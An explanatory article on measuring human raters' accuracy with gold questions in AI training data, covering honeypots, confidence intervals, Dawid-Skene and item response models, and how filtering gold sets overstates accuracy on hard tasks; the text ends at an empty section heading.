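# Estimating rater accuracy on hard tasks from tasks with known answers

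## How is a rater's accuracy measured with known answers?

A rater is a person who labels data or judges the output of an AI system. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots) pay raters to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, to flag responses that contain errors, and sometimes to write good responses themselves. Developers turn these judgments into training data. They commonly use the data to fit a reward model, which predicts which response a rater would prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters keep picking the wrong response, the language model learns from those mistakes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that this training data mixes ratings from people with ratings from other AI models, so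 nobody can trace a fault in the finished system back to one careless rater. Developers therefore need to know how accurate their raters are while the rating is still going on.

The usual way to measure a rater's accuracy is to include some questions with known answers, called gold questions. The share of gold questions that the rater answers correctly is the rater's gold accuracy. Developers use it as a proxy for target accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on the target tasks, the tasks without known answers that the developer wants done. Nobody can normally observe target accuracy, because computing it would require the answers that the developer is paying the rater to supply.

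### Qualification tests, honeypots and expert-checked subsets

A qualification test is a set of gold questions that a rater must pass before starting work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), describes it as a questionnaire in which software can mark the answers and admit everyone who reaches a minimum score. Someone still has to write the answer key, and for *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, one of the researchers did this by labelling a random 5% of the texts, about 400. The team used 100 of those as an entrance exam for 15 candidates, set the pass mark at 70% on both sentiment and emotion, and hired the three highest scorers. Because the researchers drew the exam texts at random, the exam had roughly the same mix of easy and difficult texts as the job.

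Marking is less automatic when a rating has several parts. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project on evaluating Russian-speaking language models, subject specialists wrote reference ratings with comments for every criterion, and candidates had to match them at a rate of 0.7. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, the specialist read the candidate's written reasons to judge how serious the difference was. This takes expert time, but it protects candidates who have a defensible reason for a different score.

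The weakness of an entrance exam is that raters know they are being tested. A rater can concentrate for twenty questions and then answer the next thousand carelessly. Zheng, Li and colleagues add in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017) that raters usually take such tests without pay, and many would rather not take them.

A honeypot is a gold question hidden among ordinary tasks so that the rater cannot tell it is a test. Software inserts honeypots at a fixed rate. The sample configuration in the *quality control* documentation for Potato, an annotation tool, inserts one gold item every 20 items, waits until a rater has answered ten of them, and then reports anyone scoring below 70% to the administrator, so a rater completes about 200 items before the first evaluation. For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), researchers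 hid questions with predetermined answers in each batch of work, at a rate of 5–10%, and rejected every submission that failed them. The developer pays for honeypots like any other task but gets no new labels from them.

A honeypot only works if it looks like the other tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Some raters got real gold questions, which were pairs of AI responses in which one was clearly better. Others got instructed questions, which tell the rater which option to select. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining tasks between raters who answered every check correctly and raters who missed at least one. The gap was wider with the real gold questions, so they better separated careful raters from careless ones.

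Instructed questions remain popular because they are cheap, but they only test whether a rater is reading, and an attentive rater can still judge badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, one candidate passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the other raters beyond chance on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The candidate's average kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers excluded them.

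In the expert-checked subset method, raters do the target tasks and an expert then reviews a sample of their ratings. A rater's score is the share of the sample on which the expert agrees. In *SAFETUTORS*, a benchmark for AI tutors, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) had doctoral students with teaching experience decide whether each test item really showed the teaching risk assigned to it, and a second expert reviewed a 30% sample. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), two raters independently judged whether each AI response followed its instructions, while an inspector made spot checks and the raters received regular feedback. Of the three instruments, this is the only one that measures accuracy on the target tasks themselves. It is also the most expensive per item, and its score can be misleading because the expert may also be wrong on a hard task.

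### What happens after a low score

Excluding weak raters is the harshest response, and the most common in small studies. Retraining them is gentler. The MultiProSE team told raters whenever they got a gold text wrong, and discarded labels only where accuracy stayed below 70%. A developer can also keep a weak rater's answers but give them less weight when combining them with other people's.

The score can also decide pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a contract in which the company pays a base wage plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on *n* gold questions. If the rater's effort were fixed, the element of luck in the bonus would shrink exponentially as *n* grows. But a longer test makes the bonus safer for a given level of effort, so a rater who understands the contract can ease off until the bonus is only just safe. With raters near the pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail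 outcome shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Not all raters will calculate in this way, but the result does mean that tying pay to a test can change the effort the test measures. Liu, Cai and colleagues also recommend keeping a few tens to a hundred gold questions, since raters can learn to recognise a smaller set.

### Programmatic gold

Writing gold questions by hand is slow, and a project that runs for months uses them up. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower, a company that ran rating work for other firms, proposed a solution called programmatic gold. According to Daniel and colleagues, the argument was that answer keys are difficult and costly to produce, so they should be generated from data that the crowd has already got right.

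The recipe starts with finished work that the company trusts. A program changes one detail of a correct item in a known way, choosing a kind of mistake that raters are prone to let through. Suppose the job is to confirm that a web address belongs to a certain restaurant. The program takes a confirmed pair and swaps in the address of a different restaurant with a similar name. The correct response to the new item must be "no", and the company knows exactly why, so it can show the reason to any rater who answers "yes". One confirmed item can yield many gold questions this way, and a manager who sees raters missing one type of mistake can order more of that type. (Researchers have since planted errors in AI output on the same principle.)

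If the trusted item was wrong to begin with, the answer key is wrong too. A program can also insert only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so a high score shows that a rater catches the kinds of mistakes the program inserts, but not how well they catch other kinds.

### Reading a score of 92%

Suppose a rater gets 46 of 50 gold questions right. The gold accuracy is 92%, but another 50 questions from the same pool would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard way to express this is a confidence interval, and for proportions close to 100% the Wilson interval behaves better than the simple textbook one. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

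[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a rater answers 46 out of 50 questions correctly, the plausible range for their accuracy is about 81% to 97%. They could be wrong on as few as one question in thirty or as many as nearly one in five. With the same share correct on 200 questions (184), the range would narrow to about 87% to 95%.

Many real tests are much shorter than 50 questions. The undergraduates who checked items for SAFETUTORS had to score at least 80% on a ten-question test, and a score of eight out of ten has a Wilson interval of roughly 49% to 94%. A rater who is right 60% of the time would pass such a test about one time in six, while a rater who is right 90% of the time would fail it about one time in fourteen. In the TikTok study, one candidate lost their place after missing one of three attention checks, because the resulting score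 of 67% was below the 80% cut-off. Short tests can screen out people who answer at random, but they cannot rank the remaining raters by accuracy.

The interval accounts only for chance in which gold questions were drawn. It assumes that the 50 questions are a random sample from some pool, and it estimates the rater's accuracy on that pool, not on other kinds of task. If the pool holds short factual questions and the target tasks are long mathematical arguments, the rater's accuracy on the arguments could be 60% even though the interval runs from 81% to 97%. Adding gold questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how accurate the rater is on the arguments.

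There is a further problem inside the 92% itself. When the job is to find flawed outputs, a rater can go wrong in two ways, by missing a flaw or by objecting to something sound. The true-positive rate is the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater wrongly flags. Say that 10 of the 50 gold questions contain a flaw and 40 do not:

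| Rater | Flawed outputs flagged (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 40) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Gold accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 92% |
| B | 10 | 4 | 100% | 10% | 92% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Raters A and B have the same gold accuracy. Yet A lets four flaws in ten through, which could be disastrous if the flaws are dangerous, and B catches them all at the price of some false alarms. Rater C never flags anything, and would pass a test with an 80% pass mark. In general, if a share *π* of the outputs is flawed,

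accuracy = *π* × (true-positive rate) + (1 − *π*) × (1 − false-positive rate),

so when flaws are rare the figure mostly reflects how the rater treats sound outputs.

Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in real data, on a task where raters decide whether two product listings describe the same item. Raters were good at recognising different products, since one mismatched feature is enough, and poor at recognising identical ones, since every feature has to match. Methods that gave each rater a single accuracy figure did worse than the best of the methods that estimated the two rates separately. The difference was barely visible in overall accuracy, which was around 90% for most methods, but clear in the F1 score, which measures how well a method finds the matching pairs. Simple majority voting had an accuracy of 89.7% and an F1 score of 59.1%, compared with 93.7% and 71.6% for a 1979 method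 that estimates both rates.

Agreement rates are also inflated when most items have the same answer. In IF-RewardBench, the two raters of each response initially agreed 92% of the time, but their kappa was 0.67. Given those two numbers, chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, presumably because one verdict was much more common than the other.

The remedy is to report both rates and to include enough flawed items among the gold questions to estimate the true-positive rate properly. Rater A's 60% is based on only ten items, so its Wilson interval is wide, from about 31% to 83%. The survey by Daniel and colleagues cites supporting research. One group found that an even spread of gold questions gave the most precise raters, and another named heavily skewed answers as the biggest threat to this kind of testing.

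### How many gold questions are enough?

Each gold question takes up time that the rater could have spent on a target task. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), treat this as a budget problem. Every rater answers ℓ items, of which *k* are gold and ℓ − *k* are target tasks, and the aim is to pick the *k* that makes the combined answers to the target tasks as accurate as possible. Their raters estimate quantities, such as prices, where an answer can be too high or too low. In the simplest version, the answer of rater *j* to item *i* is

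*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ξ*ᵢⱼ,

the true value plus a constant bias belonging to that rater plus random noise of the same size, *σ*², for everyone. The gold questions reveal the bias. One averages the rater's errors on the *k* gold questions, subtracts that average from the rater's other answers, and then averages the corrected answers of the *r* raters who did each target task. The expected squared error comes to

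(*σ*²/*r*) × (1 + 1/*k*).

The term 1/*k* reflects the uncertainty in the estimate of each rater's bias. More gold questions reduce it, but they also reduce *r*, because raters have less time left for target tasks. The best compromise is *k* ≈ √ℓ. A rater with time for 100 items should get nine or ten gold questions, and one with time for 400 should get about 20. If raters differ in how noisy they are as well as in bias, the best *k* is roughly √(3ℓ), or about 15 for 100 items when the smaller terms are included.

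Estimating the raters' biases and the true values together takes fewer gold questions, because this joint method also learns about each rater by comparing their answers to target tasks with other people's. The best number of gold questions per rater is then about ℓ/√*n*, where ℓ is the number of items per rater and *n* is the number of target tasks, assuming that tasks are assigned at random and there are as many raters as tasks. With 100 items per rater and 10,000 target tasks, one gold question each is enough. But this reduction depends on having the right model of the raters. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased raters and analysed the answers as if nobody had a bias, the joint method needed almost half the budget for gold questions and still did worse than the simple method.

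The √ℓ rule applies only to the pooled answers of many raters, whose individual scoring errors partly cancel. Ten gold questions are still far too few to judge one person. The rule also assumes that a rater has the same bias on the gold questions as on the target tasks. The experiments met this assumption because the researchers split a single pool of items at random into gold and target. In one of their datasets, all 155 students who guessed the prices of household goods tended to guess too low. A few known prices revealed this error, which comparing the students with one another could not.

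### Do the tests improve the final answers?

Developers often have several raters do each task and then combine their answers. Many methods for combining answers can also estimate rater quality without gold questions. These methods start by weighting all raters equally and working out the most likely answers. They then score each rater against those answers, give the better scorers more weight, and repeat until the results stop changing. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three raters and six pairs of product names. Majority voting got one pair wrong and tied on another, while a weighted method gave the most weight to the rater who agreed most with the others and got all six pairs right.

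They then compared 17 such methods on five datasets to see how much gold questions add. To study qualification tests, they used each rater's score on 20 gold questions as the starting weight, which eight of the methods allowed. The gains were mostly small. On a sentiment task with a real qualification test and 20 answers per item, accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. On the product task, with three answers per item, most methods gained between 0.2 and 1.4 points. The largest gain was 7 points, for one method on one dataset, and another method got 1.3 points worse on the same data. No method improved on a task with numerical answers.

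To test honeypots, they revealed the true answers to up to half the tasks and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy generally rose as they revealed more answers, but only a few methods improved much, and there was again little to gain on the sentiment task.

Gold questions can still be useful, especially when each item has only two or three answers. With 20 answers per item, the methods could already tell good raters from bad ones by agreement, so a test added little. Even the small gains may be overstated. In four of the five datasets, the researchers simulated the qualification test by sampling 20 of each rater's own answers to the real tasks and marking those. The test questions therefore matched the work perfectly, which is rare in a real entrance exam.

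### Gold questions on AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects apply the same checks in widely different ways. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, received 70 applications to compare and score responses. Everyone taken on first scored and ranked 100 samples that experts had labeled, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to live work. Applicants also had to give clear reasons for their judgments. Other projects leave part of the screening to the recruitment platform. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact-checkers from a pool that Prolific had already qualified for AI work, and attention checks removed only four of them.

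Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues at the Russian company SberAI asked 1,436 raters whether AI-generated images mixed up two meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bark" or "trunk" (*Un-Doubling Diffusion*, 2025). They screened raters with a training phase, an exam, honeypots (hidden tasks with known answers) and blocks based on response time. Even so, the raters reached no consensus on about one image in ten, and the researchers decline to treat the human verdicts as ground truth.

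Some checks measure only one of the two error rates. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) placed ten anchor texts in every set of 50, all of which a preliminary judgment had marked as very probably inappropriate. It accepted the work in a language if raters called more than 95% of the anchors inappropriate, so a rater who called every text inappropriate would have scored 100%. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) asked raters whether the user in a conversation was a person or a bot, and its only check was whether they recognised one blatantly bot-like conversation. A rater who always answered "bot" would have passed. This check and a requirement to finish the study together removed four of the 20 raters.

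Preference ratings are harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that many pairs of responses have no correct answer. Project leaders avoid this problem by taking their gold questions from items on which people already agree. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling tasks that call for interpretation, each rater got two gold questions mixed in with 20 ordinary ones. For one of the study's two collections of text, the researchers used only labels on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier raters had agreed as gold questions, although agreement across the whole task was low to medium.

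## Does one accuracy figure describe a rater on every task?

To predict target accuracy from a gold accuracy of 92%, a developer has to assume something about how raters make mistakes. The rater might have the same chance of being right on every task, or that chance might depend on the correct answer or the task's difficulty. For the same rater and the same harder tasks, these assumptions can give predictions as far apart as 92% and 36%.

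### A constant chance of being right

The one-coin model in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014), a paper on combining crowd ratings, assumes that each rater has a fixed probability *p* of giving the correct label, whatever the true label is. Under this model, a rater who is right on 92% of the gold questions should also be right on about 92% of the target tasks, however hard they are. The only uncertainty comes from chance variation, which the confidence interval already covers.

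The one-coin model is common in theoretical work because it is simple. It has one number to estimate per rater, and its mathematical guarantees need milder conditions on the number of items than those for more detailed models. A developer who enters a gold score in a spreadsheet as "the rater's accuracy" is also using the one-coin model, perhaps without having chosen it.

### Accuracy that depends on the correct category

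One accuracy figure can hide very different results on sound and flawed outputs, as it did for raters A and B. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that allows for this. They were concerned with errors in patient records, and wanted to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knew the patient's true answer. (Theirs is the 1979 method that did better than majority voting on the product listings.)

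The Dawid-Skene model gives every rater a confusion matrix. As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, each row stands for a true category and shows how often the rater puts items of that category into each of the available ones. Suppose a rater sorts AI responses into three groups:

| True category | Rated sound | Rated minor flaw | Rated serious flaw |
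|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Minor flaw | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Serious flaw | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The correct ratings lie on the diagonal. This rater rarely marks a sound response as flawed, but rates more than a third of slightly flawed responses as sound. If the responses in the gold questions are 80% sound, 10% slightly flawed and 10% seriously flawed, the rater's gold accuracy is 0.8 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% + 0.1 × 84% = 92%. If those in the target tasks are 40% sound, 40% slightly flawed and 20% seriously flawed, the same matrix gives an accuracy of about 80%. A developer who knows the mix of categories in the target tasks can calculate this drop in advance.

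If 50 gold questions have the 80-10-10 mix above, the bottom row of the matrix depends on only five answers. Statisticians usually combine such small counts with a prior, a starting guess that the data then adjust. The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software package is roughly equivalent to eight earlier answers in each row, 60% of them right. A rater who catches all five serious flaws therefore gets an estimate of about 75%, not 100%.

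The model also implicitly assumes that a worker does equally well on all items in a category, although some are harder to label than others, as *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out. A serious flaw in a four-line calculation and one in a forty-page proof belong to the same row. If the target tasks have the same mix of categories as the gold questions but are much harder, the model still predicts 92% accuracy.

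### Accuracy that depends on difficulty

Item response theory comes from psychometrics, where researchers developed it to design and score exams. It places people and tasks on the same scale, so that a rater's chance of being right depends on how far their ability lies above or below the difficulty of the task:

Pr(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

Each rater has an ability and each task has a difficulty. The slope *a*, or discrimination, sets how quickly the chance of being right changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. The floor *c* is the chance of getting a very hard task right by guessing, for example 0.5 when there are two options. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of being right is halfway between *c* and 1.

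For open-ended tasks, *c* is close to 0. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) models tasks with an unlimited number of possible answers, and in its model the probability of a correct answer approaches 0 as difficulty rises.

Suppose the gold questions are open-ended and equally difficult, and a rater gets 92% of them right. With a slope of *a* = 1, the rater's ability is 2.44 units above the difficulty of the gold questions, because the natural logarithm of 0.92/0.08 is 2.44. If the target tasks are 3 units harder, the rater's ability is 0.56 units below their difficulty, and the predicted accuracy is 36%. With *a* = 0.5, the same 92% implies an ability 4.88 units above the difficulty of the gold questions and 1.88 units above that of the target tasks, so the predicted accuracy is 72%.

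Both curves give 92% accuracy at the difficulty of the gold questions, so no number of gold questions at that difficulty can show which slope is right. On questions one unit harder, the curves give 81% and 87%. Gold questions at several difficulties could therefore help estimate the slope, although extending the curve beyond the hardest of them requires further assumptions.

A developer could easily create a three-unit gap in difficulty by writing gold questions about the clearest cases and using the raters on the murkiest. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, start by assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. On that scale, three units separate an item that is easier than 93% of the others from one that is harder than 93%.

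If the questions have two options, accuracy falls less because some guesses are correct. The table shows the predictions for a rater with a gold accuracy of 92% when the target tasks are 3 units harder but have the same mix of correct categories.

| Model | Open-ended tasks (*c* = 0) | Two options (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance | 92% | 92% |
| Dawid-Skene | not applicable | 92% |
| Item response theory, *a* = 0.5 | 72% | 77% |
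| Item response theory, *a* = 1 | 36% | 60% |

With a positive slope and a floor of 0.5, the curve never falls below 50%, however hard the task is. The formula therefore can't describe a task on which most raters choose the wrong answer because it looks right. Han and colleagues similarly exclude raters who are systematically wrong more often than right from their model, because they consider such raters less realistic in ordinary crowd work.

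Standard versions of the formula also give each rater only one ability. Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) object to such overall scores in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, because a rater with expertise in only one field would look unreliable overall even though their labels in that field are good. They instead trained a neural network to estimate, from an item's text, the chance that a particular rater would label it correctly. If a chemist and a lawyer got the same score on a mixed set of gold questions, the developer would still be unwise to expect them to be equally accurate on contracts.

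*Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) used item response theory to place human raters, AI raters and items on shared scales. The raters judged audio descriptions, the narration that helps blind people follow a video. On one scale, the hardest items were slightly above most raters' ability, which suggests that the ratings were least reliable on those items.

### Which model fits real ratings?

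Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, checked these assumptions against seven datasets of crowd ratings on tasks with known answers. Every task had two possible answers. The datasets ranged from 17 workers judging whether a smile was "Duchenne", the kind associated with real enjoyment, to 722 workers judging whether web pages were relevant to a search.

They first tested whether a worker has the same chance of being right on every task. For each worker, they calculated accuracy separately on the two categories, such as positive and negative tweets, and took the gap between the two figures. They then found the median gap across workers. To see how large a median gap luck alone would produce, they shuffled the category labels among the tasks 999 times and recalculated the median each time.

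| Task | Median gap | Typical median gap after shuffling | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 0.408 | 0.058 | Item response theory, by category |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.382 | 0.100 | Item response theory, by category |
| Relevance of web pages | 0.364 | 0.166 | Dawid-Skene |
| Smiles | 0.238 | 0.079 | Item response theory, by category |
| Whether one statement implies another | 0.138 | 0.088 | Dawid-Skene |
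| Order of two events | 0.085 | 0.061 | Dawid-Skene |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.065 | 0.049 | Item response theory, by category |

In five collections, the real gap was larger than the gap in any of the 999 shuffles. In the other two, event ordering and film reviews, it was larger than in at least 98% of them. A constant chance of being right is therefore implausible in all seven collections, but the gap matters much more in some than in others. For the bird images the gap was 0.408, so a worker who is right on 90% of one category would be right on only about half of the other. For the film reviews, shuffling alone produced most of the gap, and using a single accuracy figure would have done little harm.

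The evidence for differences within a category is weaker. To test for them, Burrell and Schoenebeck sorted the tasks in each category by the share of workers who got them right, then compared average accuracy on the easier and harder halves. Sorting guarantees a gap, so they again compared the real gap with those from 999 shuffles, this time shuffling responses among tasks. In ten of the 14 categories, the real gap was larger than in every shuffle, though sometimes not by much. In one category of the web page task, it was 0.338, compared with a typical 0.292 after shuffling. The difference was much clearer in one category of the smile task, at 0.419 against 0.208. There was no such difference in either category of the task on the order of events.

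The researchers then fitted the models to the data and compared them, partly by how well each predicted workers' success on tasks left out of the fitting. They needed this comparison because accuracy alone can't distinguish able workers from average workers who happened to get easy tasks. The Dawid-Skene model fitted three collections best. Item response theory, applied separately to each category, fitted the other four best, although the two methods of comparison disagreed about the tweets. A single slope for all tasks within a category was enough. The software could not hold the guessing floor at 0.5, so the researchers left it at 0, which suits two-option tasks poorly because a random guess is right about half the time.

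Han and colleagues combined both ideas in one formula, replacing the rater's single ability with one ability for each category. If all items are equally difficult and the slope and guessing terms are removed, the formula reduces to the Dawid-Skene model. They tried it on five dentists' readings of about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay and on online workers' judgments of whether one sentence implies another. On both datasets, the version with separate abilities, varying difficulty and varying slopes best predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The Dawid-Skene model predicted too many items with middling votes and too few with lopsided ones, as one would expect if some items were easy for nearly everyone.

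Their sentence data come from the same 2008 source as the implication task in the table, where the Dawid-Skene model did better. The two teams fitted and compared their models differently, so it is unclear how much item difficulty matters on that task. Both teams agree that the correct category matters. The tasks were short and quite simple, so these results are also a poor guide to hard tasks such as checking a long proof. A decline in accuracy that is hard to detect across a narrow range of difficulty can still add up to a large drop over three units of difficulty.

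### Tasks that need more effort

None of the three models has a separate term for effort. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to draw a box around every face in an image. They used 140 images, ten for each number of faces from one to 14. Drawing the fourteenth box is no harder than drawing the first, but the worker has to find all the faces and keep going. Checking a long AI response is similar, since the rater must find every claim before judging it.

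The main measure of accuracy was the overlap between the worker's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face counted as zero. As the number of faces in an image rose, accuracy fell, and workers found a smaller share of the faces and spent less time on each box. All the workers came from a pool that had already qualified for this kind of work, so passing the earlier check did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

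Pay is a possible explanation, but paying per face did not raise accuracy. Workers got the same amount for an image with eight faces as for one with 14. When the researchers instead paid a fixed four cents per face, average overlap fell from 73.7% to 69.1%. Bonuses after the task, splitting images into smaller jobs and letting workers improve one another's boxes did not raise accuracy either.

Only visible gold questions helped. These are honeypots that show workers their score, the faces they missed and the correct boxes after they submit an answer. With about one visible gold question for every four ordinary tasks, average overlap rose to 75.5%. An improved version tested workers often at the start and less often later, displayed their running score, gave bonuses for good work and blocked workers who failed repeatedly. This raised the average to 79.3%, with most of the improvement coming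 from the images with the most faces.

Some of the gain may be due to which workers stayed, since many left after a few images in the visible gold conditions and the improved version could block those who kept failing. Still, work quality stayed steady when the tests continued, but declined in the baseline and when all the tests came at the start. The same pool of workers can therefore have quite different accuracy depending on how long each task is, how much they have already done and whether they expect feedback.

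### Sentences that an AI fact-checker found difficult

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured accuracy on real AI output. They asked 475 people from Prolific to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model, using online research. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its verdicts that agreed with one another.

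The majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. It was right on 80.6% of the whole set, which implies about 82% on the sentences where the AI was more confident. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the whole set, which would make the difference larger.) The AI's own accuracy fell much further, from about 92% to 60.5%, so the majority vote was more accurate than the AI on the sentences where the AI was less confident.

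If raters had the same chance of being right on every sentence, that could not explain a drop of about 11 points. The Dawid-Skene model might explain it if the 280 sentences included more false ones and people were worse at spotting those. The published figures do not separate true sentences from false ones, so they do not show that difficulty alone caused the drop. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause, since trained raters may also make more mistakes on difficult sentences.

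Lack of effort seems to explain little of it. In a second round on the difficult sentences, the researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Average individual accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the bonus seemed to help on the sentences the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%.

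Practice helped more. By a third round, when many of the raters had done similar work before, individual accuracy was 82.7% on the whole set and 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. That implies about 84% on the rest, so the more practised raters were still around ten points less accurate on the difficult sentences. A developer who tested them only on sentences where the AI was confident would have overestimated their accuracy on the difficult ones by that amount.

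## Why are questions with known answers easier than the rest?

Someone has to find a task's correct answer before it can serve as a gold question. This may take a quick search for a short factual claim, but it could take an expert several days for a forty-page proof. A developer with a fixed budget therefore ends up with many gold questions that are quick to check and few that are slow, even if nobody meant to make the test easy.

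Expert time is costly even on simple tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) use an earlier estimate that writing gold questions about search results costs more than four times the minimum wage. By that estimate, raising the share of gold questions in one of their example jobs from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the ratings. They also repeat the CrowdFlower researchers' 2011 requirements that a gold set be small and that its questions rarely reappear, have objective answers, cover the possible answers evenly and look like the ordinary tasks. They point out that keeping the set small conflicts with all the other requirements. Hard tasks create another conflict because they have no obvious answers, so gold questions with obvious answers can't closely resemble them.

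### Developers remove the questions on which raters disagree

A cheaper way to get an answer key is to build it from the raters' own answers. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application filed in 2012 and published in 2015, describes a system that automates this. Several raters, such as three, do the same ordinary task. If enough of them give the same answer, and their past accuracy makes that answer likely to be correct, the system adds the task to the gold set. In one version, all the raters must agree.

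The system keeps checking the question afterwards. For a true-or-false question it calculates

2 × min(share answering true, share answering false),

which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly. If the figure gets too high, the system drops the question as too subjective. But raters also split on questions that have a definite answer and are simply hard. A question that 90% of raters get right has a value of 0.2, and one that 40% get right has a value of 0.8, so any cut-off between the two removes the harder question.

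Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that if careful people split 50/50 on a question, a developer can't tell from one rater's answer whether that rater was thinking or guessing. They therefore recommend gold questions that have certain answers and match the other tasks in format and distribution. Their selection method is better at meeting the first two conditions than at matching the distribution. A reward model estimates the chance that people would prefer one response to the other, and the researchers keep the pairs for which this estimate is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the human ratings on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most extreme estimates, so the answer keys are probably sound. But this method excludes close comparisons, where raters have to think hardest.

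Some published datasets have already been filtered this way. When Burrell and Schoenebeck looked for rating datasets with known answers, they excluded SpamCF because it had answers only for tasks on which all the workers agreed. If those answers are the ones the workers gave, every worker is 100% accurate on those tasks, and researchers can't use the dataset to study mistakes.

### How filtering raises the score

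Suppose 80% of the target tasks are easy, and raters get them right 90% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and raters get those right 40% of the time. Their accuracy on the target tasks is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

The developer draws candidate gold questions at random from the same tasks, has an expert write a correct answer for each, and gives every candidate to five pilot raters. A candidate becomes a gold question only if at least four of the five get it right. Provided that the pilot raters' mistakes on a given question are independent, the chances of getting in are

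easy question: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 91.9%

hard question: 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 8.7%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 735 of the 800 easy ones get in, but only 17 of the 200 hard ones. Hard questions now make up 2.3% of the gold set instead of 20%, and gold accuracy comes to about 89%, nine points above target accuracy. Other pass rules have similar effects:

| Pilot raters who must be right | Candidates kept | Hard questions in the gold set | Gold accuracy |
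|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 86% | 7.4% | 86.3% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 75% | 2.3% | 88.8% |
| All 5 | 47% | 0.4% | 89.8% |

Even a simple majority rule produces most of the gap between gold accuracy and target accuracy. The gap also grows with the share of hard tasks. If half the target tasks were hard, target accuracy would be 65%, but the four-out-of-five rule would still give a gold accuracy of about 86%.

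A longer test doesn't help, because it has the same proportion of hard questions. Under the four-out-of-five rule, a set of 50 gold questions contains about one hard question on average. A developer who knew which question that was could give it more weight, but a single answer is very little evidence of a rater's accuracy on hard questions.

The test also loses its power to tell raters apart. A second rater might be just as good on easy tasks but get 80% of the hard ones right instead of 40%. This rater's target accuracy would be 88%, eight points higher than the first rater's, but their gold accuracy would be only one point higher. Detecting that one-point difference reliably would take thousands of gold questions per person.

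Combining several ratings can make the forecast worse. The Google application proposes telling customers how accurate a majority vote of three raters will be on the same or a related task. With *A* for the raters' average accuracy on gold questions, the estimate is

3*A*²(1 − *A*) + *A*³.

A filtered score of 88.8% gives a forecast that the majority will be right on 96.5% of tasks. In the example, though, the majority is right on 97% of the easy tasks and only 35% of the hard ones, or 85% overall, so the forecast is now almost 12 points too high.

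### Raters who recognise the test

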